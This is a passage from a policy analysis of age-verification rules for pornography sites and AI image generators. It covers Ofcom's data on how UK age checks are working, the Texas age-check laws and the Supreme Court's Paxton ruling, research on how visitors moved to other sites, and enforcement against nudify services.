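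Ratings could be much more useful for generators with filters, because those filters differ and current ratings often don't reflect the differences. In the April tests, the video app Vidu rejected a request to undress a woman but accepted one to put her in a bikini. It had the same all-ages rating on Google Play as FaceTool, which made a topless picture. A simple test of each app's output would have shown this difference.

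Examiners would still have to decide what counts as sexual. The companion app Kindroid also refused to make a topless picture but supplied a bikini one, and its makers said that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". The Tech Transparency Project thought the picture broke Google's rule against degrading people. Both positions make some sense, because the answer depends on who is pictured. A bikini picture of an invented woman might reasonably get a 9+ or 13+ rating, but no age category fits one made from a classmate's school photo.

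## Britain's age checks for pornography sites

Parental controls in the app stores failed because they relied on ratings that were often wrong. Pornography sites don't need ratings, since nobody disputes that they are for adults. They only need to check each visitor's age, which British law has required since 2025. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the age-checking industry's trade body called the rollout the largest coordinated deployment of age checks that any country had seen.

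### What the Online Safety Act requires

Two parts of the Online Safety Act 2023 cover pornography. Part 5 applies to companies that publish pornography themselves, such as a studio with its own website, and has been in force for them since 17 January 2025. Part 3 applies to sites where users upload the material, including social networks and many free video sites, and its rules on pornography took effect on 25 July 2025. Both kinds of site must use age assurance that is "highly effective" at working out whether a visitor is a child. A social network is exempt from this duty if it bans pornography for everyone and can enforce the ban.

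Part 5 also covers image generators. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) explains that a picture counts as published on a service when a tool on that service generates it at a user's request, even if only that user sees it. Whoever makes the tool available is legally the publisher. A generator designed for making pornography therefore needs age checks if it has a significant number of British users or Britain is one of its target markets. Text alone is exempt, so a chatbot that only writes erotica falls outside Part 5.

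If a company doesn't intend its generator for pornography, Ofcom tells it to check whether the generator can produce it anyway. The company can then stay outside Part 5 by adding safeguards. Ofcom suggests filtering the training data, the requests and the finished pictures, and testing the filters with requests designed to get past them. A company that hosts a generator can therefore comply by using either a filter or an age check, as long as the pornography is lawful.

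Unlike the abandoned plan of 2017, the Act does not require a third of a site's content to be pornographic, and a premium section of a mixed site can fall under Part 5 by itself. Nobody therefore has to measure the pornographic share of a generator's output. How often a filter may fail is less clear. The Act requires that children are "not normally able" to encounter pornography, which presumably tolerates a rare failure, but how often a generator's filter fails depends on how hard users try to get around it.

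### The four criteria and the seven methods

Ofcom judges an age check on four criteria. Technical accuracy is how well the method works in the laboratory, and robustness is how well it works in real use, with poor lighting, cheap cameras and teenagers trying to fool it. Reliability means the method gives reproducible results and draws on trustworthy evidence. Fairness means it doesn't make many more mistakes with some groups than with others. None of these definitions specifies a maximum error rate.

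Seven methods can meet the standard if a site sets them up properly. The table describes each one and gives figures that Ofcom collected from 32 services, 19 of them pornography sites, in the second half of 2025.

| Method | What it relies on | Services offering it | Users it found to be adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | Software's estimate from a picture of the user's face | 91% | 58% |
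| Photo-ID matching | An identity document, compared with a live picture | 84% | 73% |
| Digital identity service | An earlier check that the user can reuse | 38% | 51% |
| Credit card | The rule that only adults can hold one | 34% | 40% |
| Email-based estimation | Where else the address has been in use, such as at a bank | 22% | 56% |
| Mobile operator | The operator's record that the phone's user is an adult | 9% | 44% |
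| Open banking | The age on the bank's records | 6% | 96% |

The last column doesn't measure how accurate the checks are. An adult without a credit card fails a credit-card check, and few people would log in to their bank to prove their age unless they expected to pass.

Ofcom rejects self-declaration, in which a visitor ticks a box or types a birth date. It also left out age inference, which estimates age from a user's behaviour on the service. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) points out that a child has to sign up and use the service for a while before the software has any behaviour to analyse. ChatGPT uses age inference.

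On the pornography sites, face scans made up 68% of completed checks between July and November 2025. Email and mobile-operator checks made up 12% each, although only a few sites offered them. At one company that offered five options but no face scans, over half of the checks used an email address. People seem to choose the method that requires the least of them. In an Ofcom survey, eight in ten pornography users felt uncomfortable about proving their age with a credit card.

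Photo-ID matching software reads the date of birth from a passport or driving licence, then compares the document's photograph with a picture users take of themselves on the spot. The comparison is meant to stop a teenager from using a parent's passport.

Both photo-ID matching and face scans need liveness detection, which looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a real face rather than a photograph, recording or mask. Of the 29 services that used face scans, 25 said they had it, two asked for video selfies, which serve much the same purpose, and two were still considering it. The trade body told Ofcom that fake licences and computer-game avatars typically fooled the checks only where a service had weakened its safeguards. The trade body has an interest in blaming the services that buy the checks, but its account fits the gaps that Ofcom found.

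### Facial age estimation and the challenge age

Facial age estimation software learns from many faces of known age, then estimates the age of a new face without identifying the person. When NIST, the US standards agency, tested several systems on visa photographs in 2024, even the best was wrong by about three years on average. An error of that size could let a 17-year-old pass as an adult, though it hardly matters for a 40-year-old.

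Suppose 10,000 people try to enter a site. To keep the sums simple, 500 are 15 years old, 500 are 17, 1,000 are 20, 2,000 are 28 and 6,000 are 40. Suppose too that the software's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average size of three years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.75. The chance that the software puts someone of age *a* at or above a threshold *T* is then 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 3.75), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a 17-year-old and a threshold of 18, the sum in the brackets comes to 0.27 and the chance to 39%, so about 197 of the 500 get in. Adding up all the groups gives these results:

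| Threshold | Children admitted by the scan (of 1,000) | Adults stopped by the scan (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 303 | 305 |
| 21 | 99 | 667 |
| 25 | 10 | 1,333 |

With the threshold at 18, the site lets in almost a third of the children and wrongly refuses 305 adults. A challenge age of 25 cuts the number of children let in to ten, but it sends 1,333 adults to a second check, including nine out of ten of the 20-year-olds. The other 990 children also go to the second check, and if just 2% of them pass it with somebody else's document, about 20 more get in, twice as many as got past the camera. Beyond a certain point, raising the challenge age does little good unless the second check is strong.

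The figures assume one attempt per person. At a challenge age of 21, a 17-year-old has about a 14% chance of passing. If attempts were independent, five of them would raise that to 54%. The real rise would be smaller because the same face tends to produce similar estimates, but some services limit retries or require a wait between them for this reason.

With more accurate software, whose average error was a year and a half, a challenge age of 21 would admit nine children and stop 703 adults. That is about as many children as a challenge age of 25 admits with the weaker software, but about half as many adults stopped. Ofcom therefore wants services to set the challenge age according to how accurate their software is. It also wants them to test that accuracy on different groups of people, because an average can hide larger errors for some groups. Several services relied on their suppliers'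 tests without showing whose faces the suppliers had used.

Just under two-thirds of the services with face scans had a challenge age, most often 21 and always between 20 and 25. Two pornography sites each used at least one supplier whose software had no challenge age. One called this a "no threshold model", and the other said its supplier relied on "a multi-layer AI model". Ofcom told services without a challenge age to adopt one or show that they had an equally good alternative.

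### Where the check goes

Ofcom describes four places to put an age check. A front gate shows a blank page until the visitor passes the check. A blur gate shows blurred pictures first, while an image gate shows clear ones, often of people in underwear, and requires proof of age when the visitor clicks. An in-video gate lets the film play before the check, usually until the first nudity.

Ofcom's code recommends the front gate. The other three types depend on the site recognising pornography accurately, so that none is visible without an age check. In early 2026, 42% of the pornography sites in Ofcom's sample had a front gate, 37% an image gate and 21% a blur gate. Children whose browsing Ofcom tracked spent much longer on sites with image gates than on sites with front gates, perhaps because they thought they already had access.

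An image generator with an adult mode resembles a site that checks age only before showing pornographic images. Children can use the ordinary mode without a check, so their protection depends on how well the filter recognises pornographic pictures. Requiring an age check for the whole generator would avoid this weakness, but it would also shut children out of a tool that most people use for harmless pictures. That drawback doesn't apply to a generator made for pornography.

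### The first year

The Act required Ofcom to study how well the checks were working, and Ofcom published the results in July 2026. It used its legal powers to get data from the 32 services, which it did not choose as a representative sample. Most of their data stop at the end of November 2025.

These services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The increase reflects the start of the duty more than its success. One person may account for several checks, and the monthly total peaked in August, probably because services remembered those who had already passed. On the average pornography site, 65% of the people who completed a check passed it, but the share ranged from 44% to 96% across sites. Nobody knows how many of those who failed were children rather than young-looking adults or people without the right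 card.

By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, including all of the top ten. That was up from 41 sites the previous August. Another ten blocked British visitors, which left 26 open to anyone. This is a respectable result for one year, but the top 100 account for only about a fifth of British visits to adult sites. When Ofcom sorted about 200 popular sites by their earlier traffic, around 90% of the busier ones had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the quieter ones. The number of top-100 sites with checks had also been falling since January, as sites without them grew and took their places.

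### What children did

Ofcom's best evidence on children comes from tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14. The software recorded which sites and apps each child opened during a 28-day period between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% of the children (some 56) visited a pornography site in that time. Half of those visited only sites with age checks, and the rest also visited sites without them. Of the 257 pornography sites the children visited, 121 (47%) showed pornography without any age check.

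A "visit" could last as little as one second, and the count includes children who saw only a request to prove their age. Almost two-thirds of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and 87% lasted less than thirty. Ofcom thinks many of the children were hopping between sites to find one without an age check. One 14-year-old boy alternated between Google and 15 pornography sites for 25 minutes, then stayed for a minute and a half on a site that had no check.

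Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier round, before the duty began. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight. One of them, a 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in the first round, visited 25 different sites in the second. Ofcom concluded that checks work on individual sites that set them up properly, but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites without them. The two findings illustrate this conclusion, though five children are too few to support a percentage.

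The evidence for the second half of that verdict is stronger than for the first. The short visits and the drop at Pornhub are what one would expect if the age checks worked, but nobody counted how many children tried a particular check and got through. The tracking also left out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are the hardest to tell from adults and probably the most determined. The nearest evidence for that age group comes from dating services and is discouraging. In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds in a small panel spent time on dating services that had checks meant to keep them out. Those services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness detection.

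The tracking software also could not record what people viewed on a friend's phone. Ofcom did most of its classification of sites with and without age checks in May 2026, after the tracking had ended, so it may have misclassified some that changed in between.

### Sites without checks

Search engines make it easy to find a pornography site that children can enter. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had gone there straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom tried general pornographic searches on Google in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. In a similar test of Bing in June, the figure was 54%, though differences in method make the two figures hard to compare. Search engines must minimise children's exposure to pornography but don't have to check ages. Google and Bing have agreed to look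 for solutions with Ofcom.

Ofcom also compared traffic at 58 pornography sites before and after July 2025. The sites that introduced checks lost many of their visitors. Overall traffic held steady at the 17 sites that never introduced them, but ten of these gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. American researchers have found similar shifts in states with age-check laws.

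By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into companies behind 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had since introduced checks or blocked visitors from Britain. It had fined seven companies between £50,000, for the operator of a nudify site, and £1.35 million. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography company £700,000 for having no checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Enforcement works on the companies it reaches, but Ofcom's traffic data cover about 21,000 adult sites, far more than it has investigated. Ofcom gives priority to sites that are gaining visitors because they have no checks, which is a sensible use of limited effort and removes some of the incentive to avoid introducing them.

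Age checks could also drive adults away from image generators that allow sexual content, with a worse outcome. Adults who leave a pornography site to avoid a face scan will mostly see similar films elsewhere, although some may be pirated or illegal. Those who leave an age-checked generator may end up using one whose operator ignores British law altogether and has probably spent little on filters against fake nudes of real people. The age check would then protect some children but harm the people depicted in those images.

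### VPNs and borrowed identities

A virtual private network (VPN) can send a British user's traffic through a server in another country, so that they appear to be there and get the version of a site without age checks. About 2.2 million people in the UK now use a VPN app on an average day, up from 1.2 million before the duty to check ages began in July 2025. These estimates don't show who the new users are or why they use a VPN, and many will be adults who don't want to show their passport.

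In March 2026 Ofcom surveyed 2,167 children aged 11 to 17. A quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. In a different survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around an age check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Children may not admit this to a researcher, so the true figures could be much higher. According to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), the government decided in July 2026 not to restrict VPNs.

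Some children get past the check because a parent or older sibling passes it for them or shares an account. Most services in Ofcom's sample check each user once and keep the result, so they can't tell when someone else uses the phone. Ofcom suggests repeating the check after a new login or suspicious behaviour. The operator of an image generator could do this more easily than a pornography site, because it has an account holder and a record of requests to compare. But searching those requests for signs that a user is a child also means monitoring users closely.

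### Cost and lost visitors

Age checks are cheap for most of the companies that Ofcom studied. The typical service paid an average of about 6p per check, and none paid an average of more than 30p. Most companies that could give a cost for setting up an outside supplier's system put it in the tens of thousands of pounds. A subscription site can afford that without much trouble. A free video site funded by advertising may struggle, especially if it can't recognise returning visitors and has to pay to check them again.

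Losing visitors is more expensive. Estimated daily visits to the 21,000 or so adult sites fell by about a third after the duty began. Some of the missing visitors are presumably children, whom the law is meant to keep out. Others still visit but aren't counted, because the data leave out people who connected to a VPN before opening the site. Adults seem to have cut back too. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography since the checks came in.

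Losing visitors hurts some companies more than others. One told Ofcom that its revenue had held steady because the remaining customers used the site more. Hosted image generators are probably closer to this kind of business than to the free video sites. Somebody has to pay for the computing power behind every picture, so these services tend to have accounts and paying customers already, and 6p is a small added cost. If a customer pays by credit card, the payment can also serve as the age check. Debit cards can't be used this way because children can have them.

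### Privacy

Many adults dislike the checks because they don't trust whoever runs them. One person Ofcom interviewed said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Among current pornography users who had chosen not to prove their age, 96% gave a reason to do with personal data.

They have some cause for concern. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced a security breach involving 5CA, a customer-service contractor, that may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users. They had sent photographs of the documents to appeal against decisions about their age, so the leak came from the appeals process, not the automated check. This is awkward for regulators, because Ofcom also criticises services for not offering enough appeals. An adult whom the software wrongly classes as a child needs a way to correct the mistake, and a human reviewer will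 often want to see a document.

The usual way to protect visitors' privacy is to collect less data and delete it sooner. Most pornography sites hand the check to an outside company, which looks at the face or document and returns only a pass or a fail, so the site never learns the visitor's name. One site told Ofcom that its supplier deletes face pictures and identity documents within an hour. Two social media services said they process the picture on the user's own phone, so it never reaches a server that somebody could break into.

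With a reusable credential, a user proves their age once to a digital identity service and then shows other sites a token that confirms it. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets the user show that they hold a valid credential confirming they are over 18, without revealing anything else in it. Few people use these services so far. They accounted for 2% of completed checks on the pornography sites in Ofcom's sample, and one company dropped them after a week because the process was long and visitors gave up.

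A pornography site doesn't have to keep a record of a visitor who has passed its age check, but the operator of an image generator needs some record of users' requests so that it can close the accounts of people who keep asking for illegal pictures. A leak that connected each user's passport to a list of their sexual requests would be much worse than a leak of passports alone. The operator can reduce that danger by leaving the document with an outside checker and recording on the account only that the user passed. The account still wouldn't be anonymous, since it may have a name and a payment card on it.

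### Checks on the phone and checks at 16

Some companies would like phones to check users' ages. Writing for Ofcom in June, Griffiths (2026) told the government that a layered approach, with checks at more than one stage, might work best in the longer term. Pornhub had already been accepting signals since May from other companies, including Apple, that some British users had passed an age check.

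In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, Pornhub's owner. Ofcom was concerned that Aylo might not have tested the new system enough before launching it, according to InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026). The investigation doesn't cover Apple's own checks, and Ofcom had reached no decision when it announced the case. Under the Act, the site remains responsible for keeping children out wherever the check takes place. The same rule would apply to an image generator that relied on a signal from the phone. Its operator wouldn't have to handle documents but would still have to show that the signal was good enough.

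The government plans to bar under-16s from the biggest social networks from spring 2027. Ofcom's latest work on age-check methods, *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, considers how the networks could tell who is 16. Only four of the seven methods work at that age: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and face scans. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK social media ban* that the other three can only show that somebody is 18. Face scans can be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom suggests backing them up with a second method. About 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID, and the rest might have to get some.

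The assessment matters for image generators because some operators may want more than one age limit, such as 16 for suggestive pictures and 18 for explicit ones. An operator that relied on credit cards or email addresses could enforce the higher limit but not the lower. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* that Ofcom also acknowledged that no method is "completely robust against circumvention by children". Ofcom will monitor how children get around the social media ban, including with VPNs, and publish its findings within a year of the ban's start.

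## The Texas age-check law and American records on performers

Britain's age-check law can cover a site even if pornography makes up only a small part of it, but most American state age-check laws apply only if more than a third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale study of age checks on American websites, lists 25 states with age-check laws as of April 2026. The best known is the Texas law, which the US Supreme Court upheld in June 2025. Texas also has a second law, for AI tools, which has no one-third threshold and includes a duty towards the person depicted.

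### What H.B. 1181 requires

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1181*, passed in 2023, applies to any company that "knowingly and intentionally publishes or distributes" material on a website if more than a third of it is "sexual material harmful to minors". Material must meet three conditions to count. An average person, applying community standards and judging with minors in mind, would find it designed to appeal to a prurient interest. It shows nudity or sexual acts in a way that is patently offensive for minors. Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. Simulated and animated scenes count, so a generated picture of somebody who doesn't exist can qualify.

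A site above the threshold must verify that each visitor is at least 18. It can accept digital identification, a government identity document or "transactional data", such as mortgage, education or employment records. The law does not list face scans, the most common check on British pornography sites, and Texas and the pornography industry disagree about whether it allows them. Neither the site nor any company that checks ages for it may keep information that identifies the visitor.

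The state attorney general can sue for up to $10,000 for each day a site runs without proper age checks, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gets in as a result. A site that ran without checks for 30 days and let in a child could owe $550,000. The penalty for keeping visitors' identifying information is up to $10,000 each time. Texas sued three large operators in 2024. Two settled, and the case against Aylo, Pornhub's owner, was still active in April 2026.

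The law also required sites to display warnings about the effects of pornography on the brain. The federal appeals court for Texas struck down this requirement as compelled speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*.

### The Supreme Court's decision

The Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade association, challenged the law with several website operators and a performer. They accepted that Texas could keep pornography from children, but argued that adults have a constitutional right to see much of it and that having to prove their age would deter some from doing so.

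The case depended on how strictly judges should test the law, and American courts have three main standards for this. Under rational-basis review, a law survives if the government could have had any reasonable purpose for it. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, but the appeals court applied rational-basis review and allowed them. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld them by a vote of six to three.

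Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, started from a 1968 case, *Ginsberg v. New York*, which allows states to keep some sexual material from children even though adults may see it. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the power to enforce it by ordinary means, such as requiring proof of age, as with alcohol or handgun licences. Adults therefore have no right to see the material without proving their age. On this view, the law regulates children's access and places only an "incidental" burden on adults.

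In 1997 and 2004 the Court had applied strict scrutiny to federal laws against online material unsuitable for children. Thomas distinguished those laws from Texas's as bans on speech between adults. Under the intermediate scrutiny he chose instead, Texas didn't have to show that age checks work better than filtering software on children's devices. The law could also leave out search engines and most social media, even though children find pornography there too.

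Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two colleagues, dissented. She thought the law "might well pass" strict scrutiny, but wanted Texas to prove that no equally effective method would interfere less with adults. She considered the burden on adults direct because the law picks out speech by its content and requires them to prove their age to see it. She also rejected the comparison with showing identification at a club, since a website might sell the information or lose it to hackers.

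Thomas had answered the privacy objection by saying that sites and their suppliers have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". Minocha and colleagues tested this by examining the software of Yoti, the supplier behind more than 60% of the sites where they detected age checks in the affected states. The software often collected technical details that can help to identify a user's device, and the address of the site the user wanted to enter. Yoti also passed sensitive data to other companies that users were much less likely to notice. This goes beyond what a supplier needs to establish someone's age, though none of it amounts to a leak.

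### What the decision means for image generators

*Paxton* supports a law that requires age checks for a generator's explicit pictures, as long as adults can still get them. It gives much less support to a law that makes every generator block those pictures for everyone, because the majority kept strict scrutiny for bans on material that adults have a right to see.

The decision also doesn't cover milder pictures. The Supreme Court said nobody could read the Texas definition as covering a PG-13 or R-rated film, so the R-rated movies in Altman's comparison don't need an age check under the Texas law. A state that wanted to restrict suggestive or violent pictures would need a different argument. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article by one of the challengers' lawyers in the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court, argues that the holdings are limited to rules on "harmful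 to minors" content. The lawyer has an obvious interest in a narrow reading, but the majority's argument does depend on the material being lawful for adults and unprotected for children.

The justices left open whether a site above the one-third threshold may check ages only for its sexual material or must check them for everything. The answer matters little for a site that shows only pornography, but it determines whether a 15-year-old can still illustrate a school project with the ordinary mode of a generator that also has an adult mode.

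The case also did not involve people who make pictures. Visitors to a pornography site only watch, but someone who describes a scene to a generator is arguably also expressing an idea, which a court might protect more. But an adult could still express the idea after an age check, so the majority's reasoning would probably apply in much the same way.

### Counting a third of a generator's pictures

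The one-third test suits a site with a library of videos, because an official can decide which videos are harmful to minors and calculate their share of the total. An image generator may store no library, so someone first has to decide what to count.

An imaginary hosted service has an adult mode and a public gallery. In one month it makes a million pictures, of which 200,000 meet the Texas definition. Users post 50,000 pictures in the gallery, 20,000 of them sexual. Visitors view each sexual picture there 30 times on average and each of the others 10 times.

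| What is counted | Sexual | Total | Share | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures made | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 20% | No |
| Pictures in the gallery | 20,000 | 50,000 | 40% | Yes |
| Views of gallery pictures | 600,000 | 900,000 | 67% | Yes |

The sexual share of the images a generator could make can't be calculated, because the generator can make any number of sexual or non-sexual images. If testers sent it 100 requests, half of them for nudes, and counted the sexual images, the result would mostly reflect their choice of requests.

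The first row fits the Texas wording best. The law defines "distribute" to include giving or delivering material by any means, which seems to cover a picture sent to the one user who asked for it. A picture nobody has requested has not been distributed. On that reading, H.B. 1181 would require an age check for a small website with 900 explicit pictures and 100 harmless ones, but not for the service, which delivers 200,000 sexual pictures a month.

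Other states would treat the same service differently. Tennessee's threshold is 10%, so the service would be covered if all the pictures it made were counted. Kansas sets the limit at 25% of pages viewed in a month, and the service is far above that if every gallery picture has its own page. South Dakota and Wyoming set no percentage and cover companies that deal in such material in the regular course of business, a test that is much easier to apply to a generator.

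If a court counted only the images in the gallery, a company could also manipulate the count by using its own generator to quickly add 10,000 landscapes. The sexual share would drop from 40% to exactly a third, and the law applies only above a third. A pornography site could pad its library too, but it would have to get the harmless material elsewhere. A judge might refuse to count pictures that the company had made only to avoid the law, though the text has no rule against adding them.

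### The Texas law on AI tools

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, applies to a company whose website has a public tool for creating "artificial sexual material harmful to minors". The company must verify that users are at least 18, using the same methods as a pornography site. This requirement applies whatever share of the tool's pictures is sexual, so nobody has to measure that share.

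"Artificial" here covers computer-generated material only if an actual person is recognisable in it, by their face or another feature such as a birthmark. A website that makes explicit pictures of invented people is therefore outside the new rule and subject to the one-third test instead. The rule for apps is less clear, because the sentence on age checks omits "artificial" where it mentions applications. Read literally, it covers an app that makes any sexual material harmful to minors. The omission looks like a drafting error, because the matching sentence on consent includes the word. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, an app might need an age check when a website with the same generator doesn't.

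To avoid the duty, a company must prohibit artificial sexual material in its terms and have users acknowledge those terms before they get access. It must also take "affirmative steps" to limit such material by technical means. The law's examples include filtering the training data, filtering the finished pictures and providing effective reporting tools. Ofcom offers a similar choice but also tells companies to test their filters. The Texas law doesn't say how well a filter must work, so a developer with a strict written policy and a weak filter could claim the exemption. The app-store tests found several products whose developers might do so.

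The law also requires companies without the exemption to ensure that any individual "used as a source" for the material is at least 18 and has agreed to the use of their face and body. This protects people, such as a user's colleagues, from being depicted in fake nudes without their consent.

The law allows a civil penalty for breaking the new consent rule but lists amounts only for breaching the age-verification requirements and for keeping users' identifying information. If a nudify service checked every customer's age but never asked whether the women in the photos had agreed, none of those amounts would clearly apply. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the service.

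### Where visitors went after the state laws

Three groups of economists and other researchers have studied how pornography use changed when the state laws took effect. In almost every state with a law, Pornhub blocked all users, including adults, while its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks. The studies therefore mostly measure the effect of losing access to one very popular site, and provide little evidence of how many adults would have agreed to prove their age.

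*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to estimate the effects of state age-check laws. It compared each state that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without such laws, chosen to resemble that state before its law passed. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than in the synthetic controls. Searches for the main site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The results held across many different specifications of the analysis.

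These percentages can't be added or subtracted, because each has a different starting point. Google also works out a searcher's state from the internet connection, so a Texan who turns on a VPN may drop out of the Texas figures without giving up pornography. This would exaggerate the fall.

*Are You 18?* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used data on website visits in five states with age-check laws and ten without. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) reports that this study also found that users shifted to sites without checks and that visits to 24 popular sites fell overall.

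Brown and his co-authors have the most detailed data. They followed about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let a research company record their browsing between 2022 and 2024. For each of 15 states, they compared changes in browsing in the weeks around Pornhub's closure with changes over the same weeks in states where it had not closed. Louisiana was the one state of the 15 where Pornhub stayed open, with age checks. The recording software was on the device, so it captured visits even when a VPN was running.

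Before the closures, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular pornography sites. About 2.29 of those minutes were on sites that never introduced restrictions, which the laws had no obvious way to reduce. The other 2.39 minutes were on sites that did. Of that time, 1.41 minutes stayed on the same sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute mainly to VPNs, though they couldn't directly observe VPN use. Another 0.49 minutes moved to unrestricted sites, and 0.49 minutes disappeared. Overall, the laws cut the time adults spent on these sites by about a tenth.

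The researchers found no meaningful move by users to obscure sites outside the top 25. British traffic did shift towards some smaller sites without checks, but Americans had less reason to look for such sites while XVideos and XNXX were still open.

The panel had no devices that belonged to children, whom the laws were meant to protect, and the indirect evidence about them is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24, whose habits are probably closest to teenagers', cut back less than those aged 25 to 44 and seemed to use VPNs more. But use fell further on desktop computers in households with children, where some of the browsing may have been the children's. The data also leave out private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop or laptop computers, although most pornography viewing is on phones.

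The 2.29 minutes matters most for image generators, because almost half of the viewing was already on sites that ignored the law, and even a perfect check on the other sites couldn't have affected that viewing. The share could be larger for generators, because the biggest companies mostly block explicit pictures and people who want them have already gone elsewhere. VPNs may be a smaller problem for generators, because Pornhub judged location by the internet connection alone, whereas a generator with paying customers also has their billing addresses.

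Enforcement was light during the study. States such as Florida have since sued XVideos and XNXX, so later studies could find higher compliance. But compliance was still low in August 2025, when Minocha and colleagues visited a million popular websites through connections in Texas, Georgia and New York. According to Georgia Tech's summary, they found age-check suppliers on more than 1,500 sites each in Texas and Georgia, which had age-check laws, and on over 500 in New York, which did not. They may have missed checks that appear only after a visitor logs in.

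### Records on performers

American law also requires age checks for performers. Under section 2257 of the federal criminal code, anyone who produces pictures or films of actual sex must examine an identity document for every performer. The producer has to record the performer's legal name, date of birth and any other names they have used, and keep the records available for federal inspection. Each copy must carry a notice stating where the records are kept. A first offence can bring up to five years in prison.

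The duty to keep records on performers exists to prevent children from being used in pornography. A producer must keep a performer's identifying information because somebody may question the performer's age years later, whereas a website checking ages under the Texas law must not keep a visitor's, since it needed the information only to let the visitor in.

Section 2257 suits film studios, where the producer meets the performers and can ask for their passports. An image generator may instead depict an invented person, who has no date of birth. No document can prove that such a figure is an adult, so the company has to rely on a filter that estimates how old the figure looks. If the picture shows a real person, the company could check that person's age. The federal wording mentions computer-manipulated images of "an actual human being", but Congress wrote the section for depictions of actual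 sex, and a fake nude made from a holiday photo doesn't record actual sex.

The federal records prove a performer's age but not their consent. Some states go further. Alabama's age-check law requires adult websites to get written consent from everyone shown in a private image before distributing it. The Texas rule on AI tools applies the same idea earlier, when someone uses a person's face to make the image.

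H.B. 581 doesn't explain how a company should obtain that consent. The user's word is very weak evidence, since the person most likely to lie is the one making a fake nude of a classmate. Asking users to tick a box confirming they have permission would be no more reliable than asking them to confirm they are over 18 the same way.

Under a stronger system, the company would contact the person in the photo. She would pass a photo-ID check like those on British pornography sites, and software would compare her live picture with the user's uploaded photo. If the two pictures matched and she was an adult, she could agree to particular uses, such as nude pictures made by one named account for the next month. The company would keep a record of her consent with every picture and stop making new ones if she withdrew her consent. Without a matching record, it would refuse to make any sexual picture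 from an uploaded face. Otherwise, the company would need a database of everyone who hadn't agreed, which would include nearly everyone alive.

Professional performers who want to sell generated pictures of themselves could use such a system fairly easily, and so could couples. It would stop the typical customer of a nudify service, who can't ask the woman in the photo for her consent without revealing what he is doing. Some people would still agree under pressure from a partner, which a face match can't detect.

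The system works less well without an uploaded photo. A generator may be able to draw a celebrity from a name because it learned the face from its training data. The celebrity is arguably a "source" under the Texas law, but the company has no photo to compare with a consent record. It would have to block names and check the finished picture for recognisable people, and these checks would miss most private individuals. For example, a user could describe an ex-girlfriend closely enough to get a likeness that her friends would recognise, without the company knowing she exists.

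## Age-check orders against nudify services in Britain and Australia

Regulators in Britain and Australia have told nudify services to check their customers' ages, whereas Texas requires the companies behind such services to get the consent of the person in the photo. The British and Australian cases are the most direct test so far of an adults-only rule for generators with few filters. Several small and uncooperative companies have acted as a result, but the orders do little to protect a woman whose adult colleague uploads her photo.

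### The British fine

In January 2025 Ofcom began checking whether companies that publish their own pornography were keeping children out. By May it had found that a small number of services had blocked British visitors instead of introducing age checks, while others had ignored its questions. It opened investigations into two companies, including Itai Tech Ltd, whose nudify site appeared to have no effective age check.

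Itai Tech blocked users with British internet addresses shortly afterwards, but the case continued. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the company didn't answer a formal request for information in June, and did so only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision against it in September. On 20 November Ofcom fined it £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer in time. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. Ofcom did not decide whether the site now complied, but said it would keep monitoring the block.

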